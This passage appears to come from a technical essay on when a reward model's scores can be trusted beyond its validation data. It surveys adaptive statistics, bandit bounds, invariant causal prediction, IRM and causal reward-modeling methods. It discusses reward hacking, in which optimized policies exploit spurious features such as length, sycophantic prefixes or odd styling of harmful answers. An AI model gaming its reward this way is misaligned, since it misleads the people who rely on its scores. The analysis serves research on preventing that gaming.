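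Bull calls a function deceptive if it looks as though it belongs to a smooth class but belongs to a rougher one. Even when a function may be deceptive, several standard methods can estimate it about as accurately as if its smoothness were known. But an honest confidence band for the estimate has to allow for the roughest function in the class. As Armstrong (2020) points out in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, the band's width then shrinks only at the rate for the roughest functions, however smooth the actual one is.

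### What adaptation costs a bandit algorithm

An algorithm that keeps querying the target can search for hidden bumps, but it can't use those same queries on the best option found so far. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a film service that advertises a film with one of two images and sees only how viewers respond to the image it showed. They prove that no policy can in general match, without knowing the smoothness, the best loss attainable when it is known. If a policy does as well as possible when responses vary smoothly with viewers' tastes, it experiments too little to notice a rougher case that differs in one region.

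*Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (Liu and Singh, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for functions of one variable in an RKHS. The idea of the proof, leaving out constants, is as follows.

1. Suppose an algorithm loses at most R in total over T rounds on any smooth function. Take a smooth function with a stretch of inputs whose values lie Δ below its maximum. The algorithm can visit that stretch at most R/Δ times.
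2. Divide the stretch into M intervals. At least one of them gets no more than R/(ΔM) visits.
3. Add a bump in that interval that rises Δ above the old maximum. Detecting it takes about 1/Δ² noisy measurements. If the algorithm makes far fewer, it will probably miss the bump and lose about Δ in almost every round, or ΔT in total.
4. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, a bump of width 1/M can be about M^(−ν) high. The highest bump that the algorithm can miss then has Δ of about R^(−ν/(ν+1)).

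The loss on some function in the rougher class is therefore at least of order

T / R^(ν/(ν+1))

This bound grows as the loss R on smooth functions shrinks. Suppose the rougher class has ν = 1/2, the smoother class has ν = 5/2, and there are a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm designed for the rougher class can keep its loss to about 32,000, while an algorithm that is optimal for the smoother class must lose at least 68,000 on some rougher function.

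The penalty can be larger. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (Ma and Cai, 2025) studies choices between actions whose rewards each depend on one weighted sum of the features. In one case, if a policy is optimal for smoothness 2, its loss at smoothness 1 exceeds the best attainable by a factor of order n^(4/15) after n rounds, or about 40 after a million rounds. For some other settings, their bound shows no penalty.

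Liu and Singh show that an existing method matches their lower bound for certain pairs of classes. The method runs several algorithms, each assuming a different smoothness, and shifts rounds among them. Despite the penalty, its average loss per round still tends to zero. However, the proof requires the user's list of candidates to include the true smoothness and norm bound, and the user must also choose the smoothness for which the method should be optimal. A developer with a frozen reward model cannot adapt in this way, because they make no further queries of the target.

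### Assuming that coarse and fine scales look alike

Adaptation becomes possible if the function is self-similar, which means roughly that it is as rough at coarse scales as at fine ones. Bull defines this by splitting the function into details of different sizes, each measured by a coefficient, with level j holding details about 2^(−j) wide. For a function of smoothness s and size M, no coefficient at level j can exceed M·2^(−j(s+1/2)). The function is self-similar if, for every j above some starting level, at least one coefficient between levels j and ρj reaches a fraction ε of its limit. The user chooses ε, which lies between 0 and 1, and the whole number ρ.

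The hidden spike violates this condition unless ε is tiny or ρ is large, because the function has almost no detail at widths well above 1/100 but a lot at smaller widths. If the condition holds, a statistician can measure roughness at coarse scales, where the data are informative, and infer it at scales too fine to observe. Bull constructs an honest band that adapts in this way. Gur and colleagues do the same for their bandit problem and show that self-similarity leaves the best attainable loss unchanged, so the condition makes the hard functions' roughness detectable without excluding those functions.

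Bull argues that self-similar functions are typical. If we draw every coefficient uniformly at random between its limits, the function is self-similar with probability 1. But the ε and ρ for which this holds need not be the ones the user chose. The random draw also spreads roughness across every scale, which may not be true of human judgement. A tester who compared only answers that differ in many ways could easily miss the few one-word changes that reverse an answer's value, as in the mushroom example.

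There is also little room to weaken the condition. Bull proves that adaptation becomes impossible again if the stretches without significant detail may grow faster than the definition allows, even if the user knows M.

Armstrong shows that the choice of ε matters however much data the user collects. Under self-similarity, the error at a fine scale can be up to 1/ε times the error inferred from the coarse scale. An adaptive band must therefore be wider by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2s+1)). For s = 1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the band about ten times as wide. The user cannot estimate ε from the data either, so a band that allows for ε = 0.0001 needs the full extra width even when the actual function satisfies the condition with ε = 0.1.

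Bull suggests that users could set ε and ρ from knowledge of their field, or by convention, as they do with the 95% confidence level. Knowledge of the field would be a good reason, but the comparison with the 95% level seems wrong. A confidence level expresses how much risk the user accepts, whereas a value of ε is a claim about the function. If that claim is false, the band may fail far more often than 5% of the time.

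### Estimating the norm with random functions

Proofs about kernel methods still assume a known norm bound, as *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) does. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to replace the assumed bound with an estimate that has a statistical guarantee. After each measurement, their method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the data so far, up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of at least 500 bumps. Some are centered at the measured inputs, with weights set to fit the measurements. The others have random positions and random weights between −1 and 1.

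The formula for sums of bumps gives the norm of each random function. The method discards some of the largest of the 1,000 norms and uses the largest that remains as its bound. A neural network supplies a minimum value for the bound, but the guarantee does not depend on the network.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the true norm is like a 1,001st draw and is probably not among the highest. Tokmak and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the bound exceeds the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. With 1,000 random functions, the method can then discard just under 80.

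In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. This is well within the guarantee, but the test was easy. The method compares each function with sums of 500 bumps whose weights are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Such a sum typically has a norm of about √(500/3), or 13, before the method fits it to any data. The test functions were also sums of random bumps, but scaled to smaller norms, so they were smoother than the comparison functions.

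Tokmak and colleagues also used the estimate in a safe search similar to SafeOpt. In six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, their search improved the controller without a safety violation, while SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated the safety limit. Their search also stayed safe through 30 rounds of tuning a real pendulum's controller. These tests are more convincing because their reward functions weren't built out of bumps. But the true norms are unknown, so the tests show that the search stayed safe without showing whether the estimates exceeded the true norms.

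### Where the upper limit comes from

A short calculation shows how little the data contribute to the upper limit. Suppose the measurements are noise-free, and let s be the smallest-norm function through them. For any function f in the RKHS that passes through the same measurements,

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

The data determine the first term, which is the lower bound. The second term is the norm of a remainder that is zero at every measured input, and the data don't constrain its size. For the random functions, this remainder depends on the positions of the measurements and the random bumps, but not on the measured values. The margin the method adds to the lower bound therefore comes from the user's settings for the number of bumps and the range of their weights. If 100 readings are all zero, the method returns the same bound whether or not there is a spike between them.

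Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge most of this, including that the true function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They write that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting, with a prior on the function. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed norm bound also restricts the possible functions, and that their own bound at least tightens as measurements accumulate. This is a fair defense of the method as a practical tool, but the 90% is a probability under the user's prior. Users have no reason to expect the bound to hold in 90% of real problems unless the prior resembles the problems they meet.

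An earlier version of the method, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true function's norm. The 2025 paper criticizes this assumption because it is unclear which functions satisfy it. The assumption is also very close to assuming a norm bound outright, because a user can compute the average norm as precisely as desired. The true norm is then assumed to be no larger than a number determined by the user's settings and the data.

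Wenzel and colleagues do use the measured values to estimate the remainder. They sample the function on successively finer grids and, for each grid, calculate the smallest norm of any function that matches the samples. This norm rises with every refinement. If the function is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the gap between the squared norm and its true value shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. They fit a curve of this form and estimate the true norm from the value at which it levels off. For sin(2πx) under one Matérn kernel, the estimate was 64.73 and the true norm 64.69. A second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It reached or exceeded the true norm in 15 of the 16 cases where they knew it, and fell short by 0.002% in the other.

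The theory concerns the limit of ever finer grids, and Wenzel and colleagues concede that applying it to finitely many points is partly heuristic. A narrow, smooth bump between the points of the finest grid would leave the fitted curve unchanged and could make the true norm far larger. The method also requires noise-free measurements on a dense grid, which limits it to a few dimensions in practice. It suits their example, a chemical reactor controller that runs slowly but can be computed exactly at any input, but not human judgements of text, which are noisy, expensive and spread over an enormous space.

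### Are the new assumptions easier to judge?

An RKHS norm of 50 is hard for an engineer to interpret, but anyone can plot a few of the random functions and see whether they look like plausible responses of a robot. An engineer who has tuned many similar robots could also compare the functions with past results. This would assume that the next robot resembles the earlier ones, which is a familiar kind of judgement.

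Self-similarity has the advantage that ε does not depend on the units of measurement. A tester can also check whether roughness follows a steady trend across the scales the data cover. Similar conditions first arose in the study of turbulence, where there is some physical reason to expect the same pattern at many scales. With fitted curves, if a finer grid is feasible, a user can check whether the next norm falls on the curve.

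These checks are harder for a reward model. Nobody knows what a typical function from texts to human judgements looks like, and plotting random sums of bumps in a space of text representations would not help much. A developer could collect judgements of answers that differ by a paragraph, a sentence or a word, and compare the largest changes in value at each scale. This would give useful evidence about self-similarity, but there are too many one-word changes to judge them all, and the few that reverse an answer's value matter most.

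### Roughness where nobody took samples

Even a perfect estimate of roughness would apply only to the region the samples cover. Bull and Armstrong assume observations across the whole interval on which the band must hold, and Wenzel and colleagues place their grids over the whole domain. In the toy case, unlimited noise-free data on [0, 1] would rule out hidden spikes there, but not the rounded version of target B. Self-similarity would not help, because it relates a function's behavior at different scales, not in different places.

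Roughness often varies from place to place. The reactor controller is smooth in some regions and abrupt in others, and Wenzel and colleagues recommend estimating a separate norm for each region. Tokmak and colleagues expect the roughest behavior in the unsafe regions, where a safe search takes no samples. Their example is a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a constant at every step. The system settles toward equilibrium if the constant is 0.9999 but moves away exponentially if it is 1.0001. Measurements from the stable side would suggest a much smoother function than the one on the unstable side.

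Tokmak and colleagues respond by estimating norms within small cubes around the measured inputs, which limits how far each estimate must extrapolate. When a developer optimizes against a reward model, the outputs may not stay that close to the data.

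## Causal invariance across environments

Causal methods start from the process that produces a target, whereas a bound on the target's slope or norm restricts only its shape. If an outcome depends in a fixed way on its direct causes, a prediction from those causes stays valid when other parts of the system change, while a prediction from anything else may fail. To find predictions that stay valid, researchers compare data from several environments, meaning settings in which some of the causes differ.

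### Predicting from a cause and from an effect

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example with two inputs, X1 and X2, and an outcome Y:

- X1 = noise of variance v
- Y = X1 + noise of variance v
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

We can think of Y as how well a student understands a subject, X1 as the teaching that produced the understanding, and X2 as an exam mark that reflects it. The environments are two schools, with v = 1 in the first and v = 4 in the second. Predicting understanding from both inputs by least squares gives X1 a weight of 1/(v + 1) and X2 a weight of v/(v + 1).

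| Inputs used | Weights at v = 1 | Weights at v = 4 | Squared error at v = 1 | Squared error at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X2 alone | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Within either school, the regression on both inputs has the lowest error, because the mark carries information about understanding that teaching does not. But its weights differ between the schools. The part of understanding that teaching does not explain grows with v, while the mark's own noise stays at 1, so the regression gives the mark more weight in the second school. In a regression on X1 alone, the weight is 1 in both schools, because Y is always X1 plus something unrelated to X1.

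Suppose someone leaks the exam paper in the second school and every student gets a mark of 10. The predictor fitted there, 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, predicts about 8 for students whose understanding still averages 0, and its squared error rises from 0.8 to about 71. The predictor that uses X1 alone still has an error of 4. An optimizer that can raise marks without raising understanding has the same effect as the leak.

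Pooling the data from the two schools does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of students, least squares gives weights of 0.29 and 0.71, the second of which is on the mark. One alternative is to train for the lowest error in the worse of the two schools, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the schools' errors. Minimizing any such average leaves a weight between 0.5 and 0.8 on the mark.

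### Testing subsets of the inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. They assume that some set C of the inputs has a fixed linear relation to Y. The noise in this relation must be independent of the inputs in C and have the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set if the differences between environments do not act on Y itself. Everything else may change in any way, and the researcher does not need to know what changed. The procedure has three steps:

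1. For every subset of the inputs, regress Y on that subset and test, at significance level α, whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

With probability at least 1 − α, every reported input belongs to C. This is because C satisfies the hypothesis, so the test discards it with probability at most α. If C remains, any input that belongs to every remaining subset must belong to C.

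The guarantee limits false discoveries, but the procedure may still miss true causes. Suppose that, unlike in the example above, the noise in Y has variance 1 in both schools, but teaching varies more in the second school and the exam is noisier there. Given enough data, only the subset {X1} passes, and the procedure returns X1. If teaching instead varies equally in both schools, Y has the same distribution in both, so the empty subset also passes and the procedure returns nothing. With a single environment, the empty subset always satisfies the hypothesis, so the procedure cannot identify any causes.

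In the original example, every subset of the inputs fails. Even the regression on X1 has a residual variance of 1 in one school and 4 in the other, because the noise in Y changed. Arjovsky and colleagues cite this as a reason to want a different method. The failure is still useful because it shows that no subset of the measured inputs satisfies the assumption.

A researcher with only one dataset can split it into environments, but only by a variable that Y does not influence, such as one fixed before Y. Preference data could be split by the source of the prompt, but not by whether the annotator asked for a second opinion, because the annotator's judgement affects that decision.

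The procedure also needs inputs that could plausibly be causes. Individual pixels and words are poor candidates, because a single pixel does not make an animal a cow and a single word rarely makes an answer good. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give about a billion.

### Learning a representation with one best predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for raw inputs such as pixels. It learns a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w that acts on those features. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is

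minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over all training environments e, such that w is the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every one of them

In the school example, a representation that keeps only teaching satisfies the constraint, but one that keeps the mark does not, because the best weights differ between the schools.

This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and asks only whether multiplying its output by a constant would reduce the error:

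minimize Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

If the best multiplier is 1 in every environment, the penalty is zero. The pooled predictor with weights 0.29 and 0.71 does not meet this condition, because its best multiplier is 0.85 in the first school and 1.05 in the second.

For any linear predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the slope is zero when

v·(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

The right-hand side is the same in both schools, but v makes the left-hand side four times as large in the second. Both sides must therefore be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The error term is smaller when a = 1, which gives the predictor that uses teaching alone. This predictor satisfies the condition for every v, including values far outside 1 to 4, so in this linear example two environments are enough to extrapolate to all the others.

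### How many environments are enough?

The example has only one misleading input, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with many. In its model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d environmental features have a relation that varies. If the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the best solution to the IRM objective relies on environmental features, provided the environments are distinct enough. A predictor that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the right one. If the wording and format of answers contributed a thousand such features, a developer would need more than a thousand environments.

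For nonlinear representations, no such count is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on nearly all the training data and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the center of each training environment in the space of environmental features. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. With a thousand environmental features, and balls whose radius is about 1.4 times the typical distance of a data point from its center, a fraction of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ of the training data falls outside, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, nearly all the data falls outside the balls. If the environmental features' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of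 the time.

This is the same problem as with targets A and B in the toy case, but with environments instead of points. If the training environments covered the space of possible environments, they would rule out the bad predictor, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then work about as well.

The practical version of IRM has a further weakness, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates with two bits of input. The setting simplifies Arjovsky and colleagues' handwritten-digit test. One bit represents a digit's shape, which disagrees with the label at a fixed rate. The other represents its color, which disagrees at its own rate in each training environment and at 90% in the test environment. The last three columns show test error, measured as half the squared error. Always predicting 0 would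 give an error of 0.5.

| Shape disagrees | Color disagrees in training | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% and 20% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 20% and 25% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In the first case, ordinary training relies on color and gets 90% of the test labels wrong, while IRM ignores color. In the second case, practical IRM does worse than ordinary training.

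A short calculation shows how practical IRM can use color without being penalized. Labels are −1 or 1. When shape and color both indicate 1 in the first training environment of the second case, the average label is 0.946 and practical IRM predicts 0.956. When shape indicates 1 and color indicates −1, the average is 0.385 and the prediction is 0.294. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low, and these errors cancel when the method checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a single number would improve them. The errors cancel in the second environment too. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments. They also find IRM extremely fragile when it works from samples, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population usually is not in a finite sample.

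Comparisons on realistic tasks were no more encouraging. Kamath and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, found that ordinary training with current models and data augmentation matched the state of the art on new environments. Kamath and colleagues partly defend IRM by noting that Rosenfeld's nonlinear example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize each one. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues likewise argued in 2021 that IRM can beat ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially. These points narrow the criticism, but they give no reason to trust IRM on outputs that an optimizer has moved far from all the training environments.

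### Causes pushed beyond their observed range

Even a perfect method for finding causes would not establish their effects outside the range of the data. The leaked exam changed the relation between marks and understanding, but the predictor that used teaching remained accurate because the amounts of teaching stayed within the usual range. The data don't show what ten times as much teaching would do.

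In the soup version of the toy case, salt affects taste, and may do so in the same way in every kitchen. But if no kitchen has used more than 1 unit of salt, targets A and B are both invariant across all the kitchens. The length-scoring reward model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe may be another such case.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, distinguish two kinds of interventions on the inputs, where an intervention is a change to how some variable in the system gets its value. A set of interventions is support-reducing if the inputs stay within the support of the training data and support-extending if some leave it. Suppose the training data determine the causal function (the function that gives Y from its causes, apart from noise) everywhere on their support. For support-reducing interventions, this is enough to find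 a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error, under mild conditions on the interventions, even if the correlations among the inputs change completely.

If an intervention moves inputs outside the support of the training data, predicting the outcome requires an assumption about the form of the function that relates them. Christiansen and colleagues require that any two candidate functions that agree on the support agree everywhere. Linear functions satisfy this, as do differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support. Assuming only that the function is continuous is not enough, because for any predictor, some causal models fit the training distribution exactly but make the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best attainable by an arbitrarily large amount.

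Assuming a limit on the function's slope, as the Lipschitz bounds do, gives an intermediate result. If the slope is at most K, and the interventions move inputs at most a distance δ outside the support and remove any hidden common causes of the inputs and the outcome, then the excess squared error is at most 4δ²K². In the toy case, K is 1 and δ is 2, so the bound is 16. This is the square of 4, the largest gap that the Lipschitz constants allowed, so knowing that the relation is causal does not tighten the bound.

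### When noise reveals the function beyond the data

Assumptions about noise can sometimes supply the missing information. Most regression models add noise after applying the function, Y = g(X) + noise. Observations at X = 1 then scatter around g(1) and carry no information about g(1.5). Engression, a method that Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, explain and extend, assumes that the noise enters first:

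Y = g(X + noise)

If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one observation in 740 at X = 1 has noise above 0.75. The outcome for such an observation is g evaluated at a point above 1.75, even though X never exceeded 1.

The researcher cannot see the noise, but if g is strictly increasing, the largest outcomes at a given X came from the largest noise. The 90th percentile of Y at X = 1 is then g(1 + q), where q is the 90th percentile of the noise. Because a shift in X has the same effect as an equal shift in the noise, comparing percentiles at different values of X identifies both g and the noise distribution. In practice, engression trains a neural network to turn X and a random number into simulated outcomes that match the whole distribution of the real ones.

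How far this reaches depends on the noise. Getting to x = 3 from x = 1 would take noise of eight standard deviations, which occurs about once in 10¹⁵ observations. Target B is also outside the guarantee, because it does not keep increasing. Šola and colleagues use the same idea to predict the effects of drug combinations from trials of one drug at a time. Their theory requires the part of the model that combines the inputs to be strictly monotone in the noise. They acknowledge that neither their neural network nor the original engression software enforces all the theory's assumptions.

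The usual assumption for reward models is the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to adding random noise to the difference between two answers' values after the function t has produced them. Noise added at that stage does not help here. One could instead assume that annotators misread an answer and then judge the misread version accurately. But misreading an answer does not slightly raise or lower a single quantity, so it is unclear what X + noise would mean for text.

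### What invariance would mean for a reward model

In the school example, students with the same mark could differ in understanding. A reward model, however, scores the same prompt and complete answer that the human judges. If the standard of judgement stays the same, the relation between the complete text and its target value is the same in every environment by definition. This invariance does not justify trusting the reward model's scores under optimization, because the optimized policy produces texts that nobody has judged.

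An informative assumption has to concern features of the text. Let c(x) be the features that determine an answer's value t(x), perhaps its accuracy, relevance and clarity. Suppose the proxy also depends only on c(x) and matches the target on the validation data. Then it also matches the target on every new answer that shares these features with some validated answer, however strange the new answer is in other respects. A harmful answer with cat emojis in place of spaces, as in Fluri's example, would get the same low score as the plain version.

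This warrant fails if the proxy depends on something outside c(x), or if the optimizer produces values of c(x) that no validated answer had. Recent methods for causal reward modeling address the first problem.

### Penalizing features named in advance

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make a reward model insensitive to a chosen spurious feature Z, such as length. Ideally, an answer would get the same score if Z had been different and everything that Z does not affect had stayed the same. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in Z, which are hard to produce because, for example, turning an answer of length 100 into the one its author would have written at length 50 takes more than a simple edit.

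Wang and colleagues therefore impose the weaker condition that the reward model's output be statistically independent of Z. They sort the answers into bins by Z and penalize differences in the distribution of outputs between bins. The unconditional version compares the bins across all answers, while the conditional version compares them separately for preferred and rejected answers.

They call independence "merely a necessary condition" for the invariance they want. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers to programming questions and underrates long answers to factual ones by the same amount. The distribution of scores could be identical in every length bin, although length affects every score. Independence is also necessary only if their causal diagram is right. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, a perfect reward model would give longer answers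 higher scores on average, and the penalty would make it less accurate.

They tested the method on Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, after using each reward model to train it further.

| Measure after training | Ordinary reward model | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which all 50 sampled answers had the planted phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
| Restaurant reviews: bias from mentions of price | 18.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
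| Restaurant reviews: accuracy when price is mentioned | 71.5% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Film reviews: bias from mentions of comedy | 20.1 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| Film reviews: accuracy when comedy is mentioned | 75.8% | 56.4% | 89.5% |
| Average discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The planted phrase was "Yes, you are right." In the training pairs, it opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. The prompts contained a user's tentative suggestion that was correct, so agreeing was not a mistake. The penalty suppressed the phrase, but this is weaker evidence that it would stop a model from agreeing with false claims.

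The model had to classify each review as positive or negative, and the researchers altered the data so that every positive review was linked to one topic. A bias of zero means mentioning the topic does not affect the classification. The conditional version nearly removed the bias from price and raised accuracy, but on the film reviews it reduced bias and greatly lowered accuracy. The discrimination score measures how much gender, race and age affect decisions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. In a separate experiment on length, stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

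The researchers had to identify the spurious feature each time, by supplying the planted phrase, the length bins, topic labels for the reviews, or a list of demographic terms sorted into 60 groups. They claim that the method learns true causality, but explain in a footnote that "true" represents the user's belief about what is true. The penalty enforces the user's belief about which features should not matter, and the model can still use any feature the user did not think of.

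### Splitting the representation without naming features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, aim to remove that requirement. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a causal part and a non-causal part. Only the causal part feeds into the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second network learns to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. A final component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which keeps the network from discarding information altogether.

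CausalRM predicted human preferences somewhat better than the alternatives. On mathematics, it picked the preferred answer in 70.1% of pairs from the training distribution and 85.6% of pairs from other datasets, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for a standard reward model. On dialogue, it did so in 72.3% of pairs from the training distribution and 62.3% of pairs from other datasets, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the standard model. Language models trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems from the training distribution, while those trained against the standard reward model solved 67.8%.

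The researchers tested invariance on two features, length and a planted prefix. On the mathematics data, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length. To test the prefix, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data, then added it at random to 30% of both kinds of answer in the test data. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on the original dataset, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

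This is a strong result, but the training objective does not explain it well. The second network pushes information that predicts preferences out of the non-causal part, whether causal or spurious, and the preference loss favors keeping all such information in the causal part. If the researchers inserted the prefix independently in the two answers, choosing the answer with the prefix, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right for 80% of the training pairs. This is more accurate than CausalRM was on ordinary dialogue, so one would expect the prefix to end up in the causal part. The limit on information may have helped, but a rival method with a similar limit lost 4.0 points.

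Peters and colleagues' result about a single environment suggests caution about CausalRM, which trains without environment labels or interventions. A single set of preference pairs doesn't show that a predictive prefix is spurious. If the method separates causes from other features, it does so through the network's tendencies and the strengths of the penalties. These may work well for a fixed prefix and for length, but not for whatever feature an optimizer finds next.

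### Training on counterfactual rewrites

Another approach is to have a language model write the counterfactual answers. Crome, a method from 2025, trains reward models on two kinds of rewritten answer pairs. In some pairs, the rewrite makes an answer better or worse in a respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In others, the answers differ mainly in respects that should not matter, and the reward model learns to treat them as tied. Crome requires a list of the attributes that matter for each question, which a language model supplies, but not a list of spurious features.

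Listing the attributes that matter is probably easier than foreseeing every way to cheat. The list also makes the assumption about c(x) explicit, so people can read it and object to it. But the language model that writes the list and the rewrites is itself a proxy for human judgement. If it omits an attribute, or changes an answer's meaning while changing its style, the reward model learns the mistake from training data that appear valid.

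Christiansen and colleagues describe data augmentation as a way to enlarge the support of the inputs, and rewrites have the same effect. Pairing a harmful answer with its cat-emoji version and labeling the pair a tie adds a previously unseen style to the training data. The label follows from the assumption that style is irrelevant, so it needs no human judgement. If that assumption is right, the rewrite is as good as a new comparison. Styles that the language model never writes stay outside the support.

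### Environments that nobody has collected yet

Developers can test a claim of invariance on environments they already have. They could group human comparisons by the source of the prompts, the pool of annotators and the version of the policy that wrote the answers. If the reward model's score captures everything that matters, a given difference in score should correspond to the same win rate in every group. For example, answers that the model predicts will win 73% of the time should win about that often in each group. If they won 73% of the time among the starting policy's answers but 55% among a later policy's, that would refute the claim, provided the samples were large enough and the annotators applied the same standard.

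Such a test can miss errors that cancel, as in Kamath's example, so developers would also need to check each kind of answer separately within each group. Even if every check succeeds, the result covers only the environments compared. Rosenfeld's predictor, for example, would pass in all of its training environments and fail in a distant one.

Optimization creates an especially unfavorable environment far from the validation data, because training selects the next policy's answers for high scores. Fresh comparisons could refute invariance for that policy but could not confirm it for the one after. Extending the claim that far requires a belief about what will stay fixed. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) argues more generally that nobody can infer causal relations from observational data without some "unfalsifiable causal assumptions". Developers can replace some of these assumptions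 with experiments in which they edit answers and ask people to judge the results, but the optimizer may find changes that nobody chose to test.

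## Understanding how the evaluator computes its score

A mercury thermometer checked only between 0 and 50 °C will probably read correctly at 100 °C. We can expect this because we know how the thermometer works: mercury expands almost evenly as it warms. We also know it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. If developers understood a reward model this well, they might be able to trust its scores on answers that nobody has judged. With current tools, they can explain parts of what reward models do, but far too little to justify that trust. Even a full explanation of the network would not tell them whether people value what it rewards.

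### Three premises

The argument from mechanism to trust on new inputs needs three premises:

1. The account of the mechanism is complete, so nothing it omits changes the score by much.
2. The account still holds on the new inputs.
3. The features that the reward model rewards are what the target values on those inputs.

A thermometer can fail in each of these ways. Its tube may widen toward the top, which someone who knew only about the mercury would miss. The mercury may freeze. Or the thermometer may hang in direct sunlight and correctly show the temperature of its bulb, which is hotter than the air.

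Let m(x) be the score that the account predicts for input x. The gap between proxy and target then splits into two parts:

p(x) − t(x) = [p(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − t(x)]

p − m is small if the account is complete and still holds, and m − t is small if the rewarded features are the right ones. Inspecting the network provides evidence only about p − m, because the target is not in the network. In the toy case, the proxy returns its input, so we have an exact account of it and p − m is zero everywhere. But at x = 3, m − t is 0 under target A and 4 under target B.

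A list of the network's weights is also an exact account, and the developer already has it, but using it makes m identical to p, so m − t is still the whole gap. A useful account has to be simple enough for people to compare with what they value. If the rule were "one point for every source cited", people could object to it before anyone exploited it, because they can imagine an answer full of irrelevant sources.

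Developers can compute both p and m for any answer, so they could measure p − m on every output of an optimized policy and discard the outputs where it is large, or use m as the score instead. Neither approach requires proving anything about all possible inputs. This is an advantage over assumptions about the target, which developers can check only by collecting judgements. However, nobody has such an account of a large reward model, and the premise about what people value would still need separate support.

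### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a related difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn what the chemicals would do to people. To justify this, they need to know that the relevant mechanism works similarly in both species. But if they can learn this only by tracing the mechanism in people through to its effect, they will already know what the chemical does to people, and the rat tests will be unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

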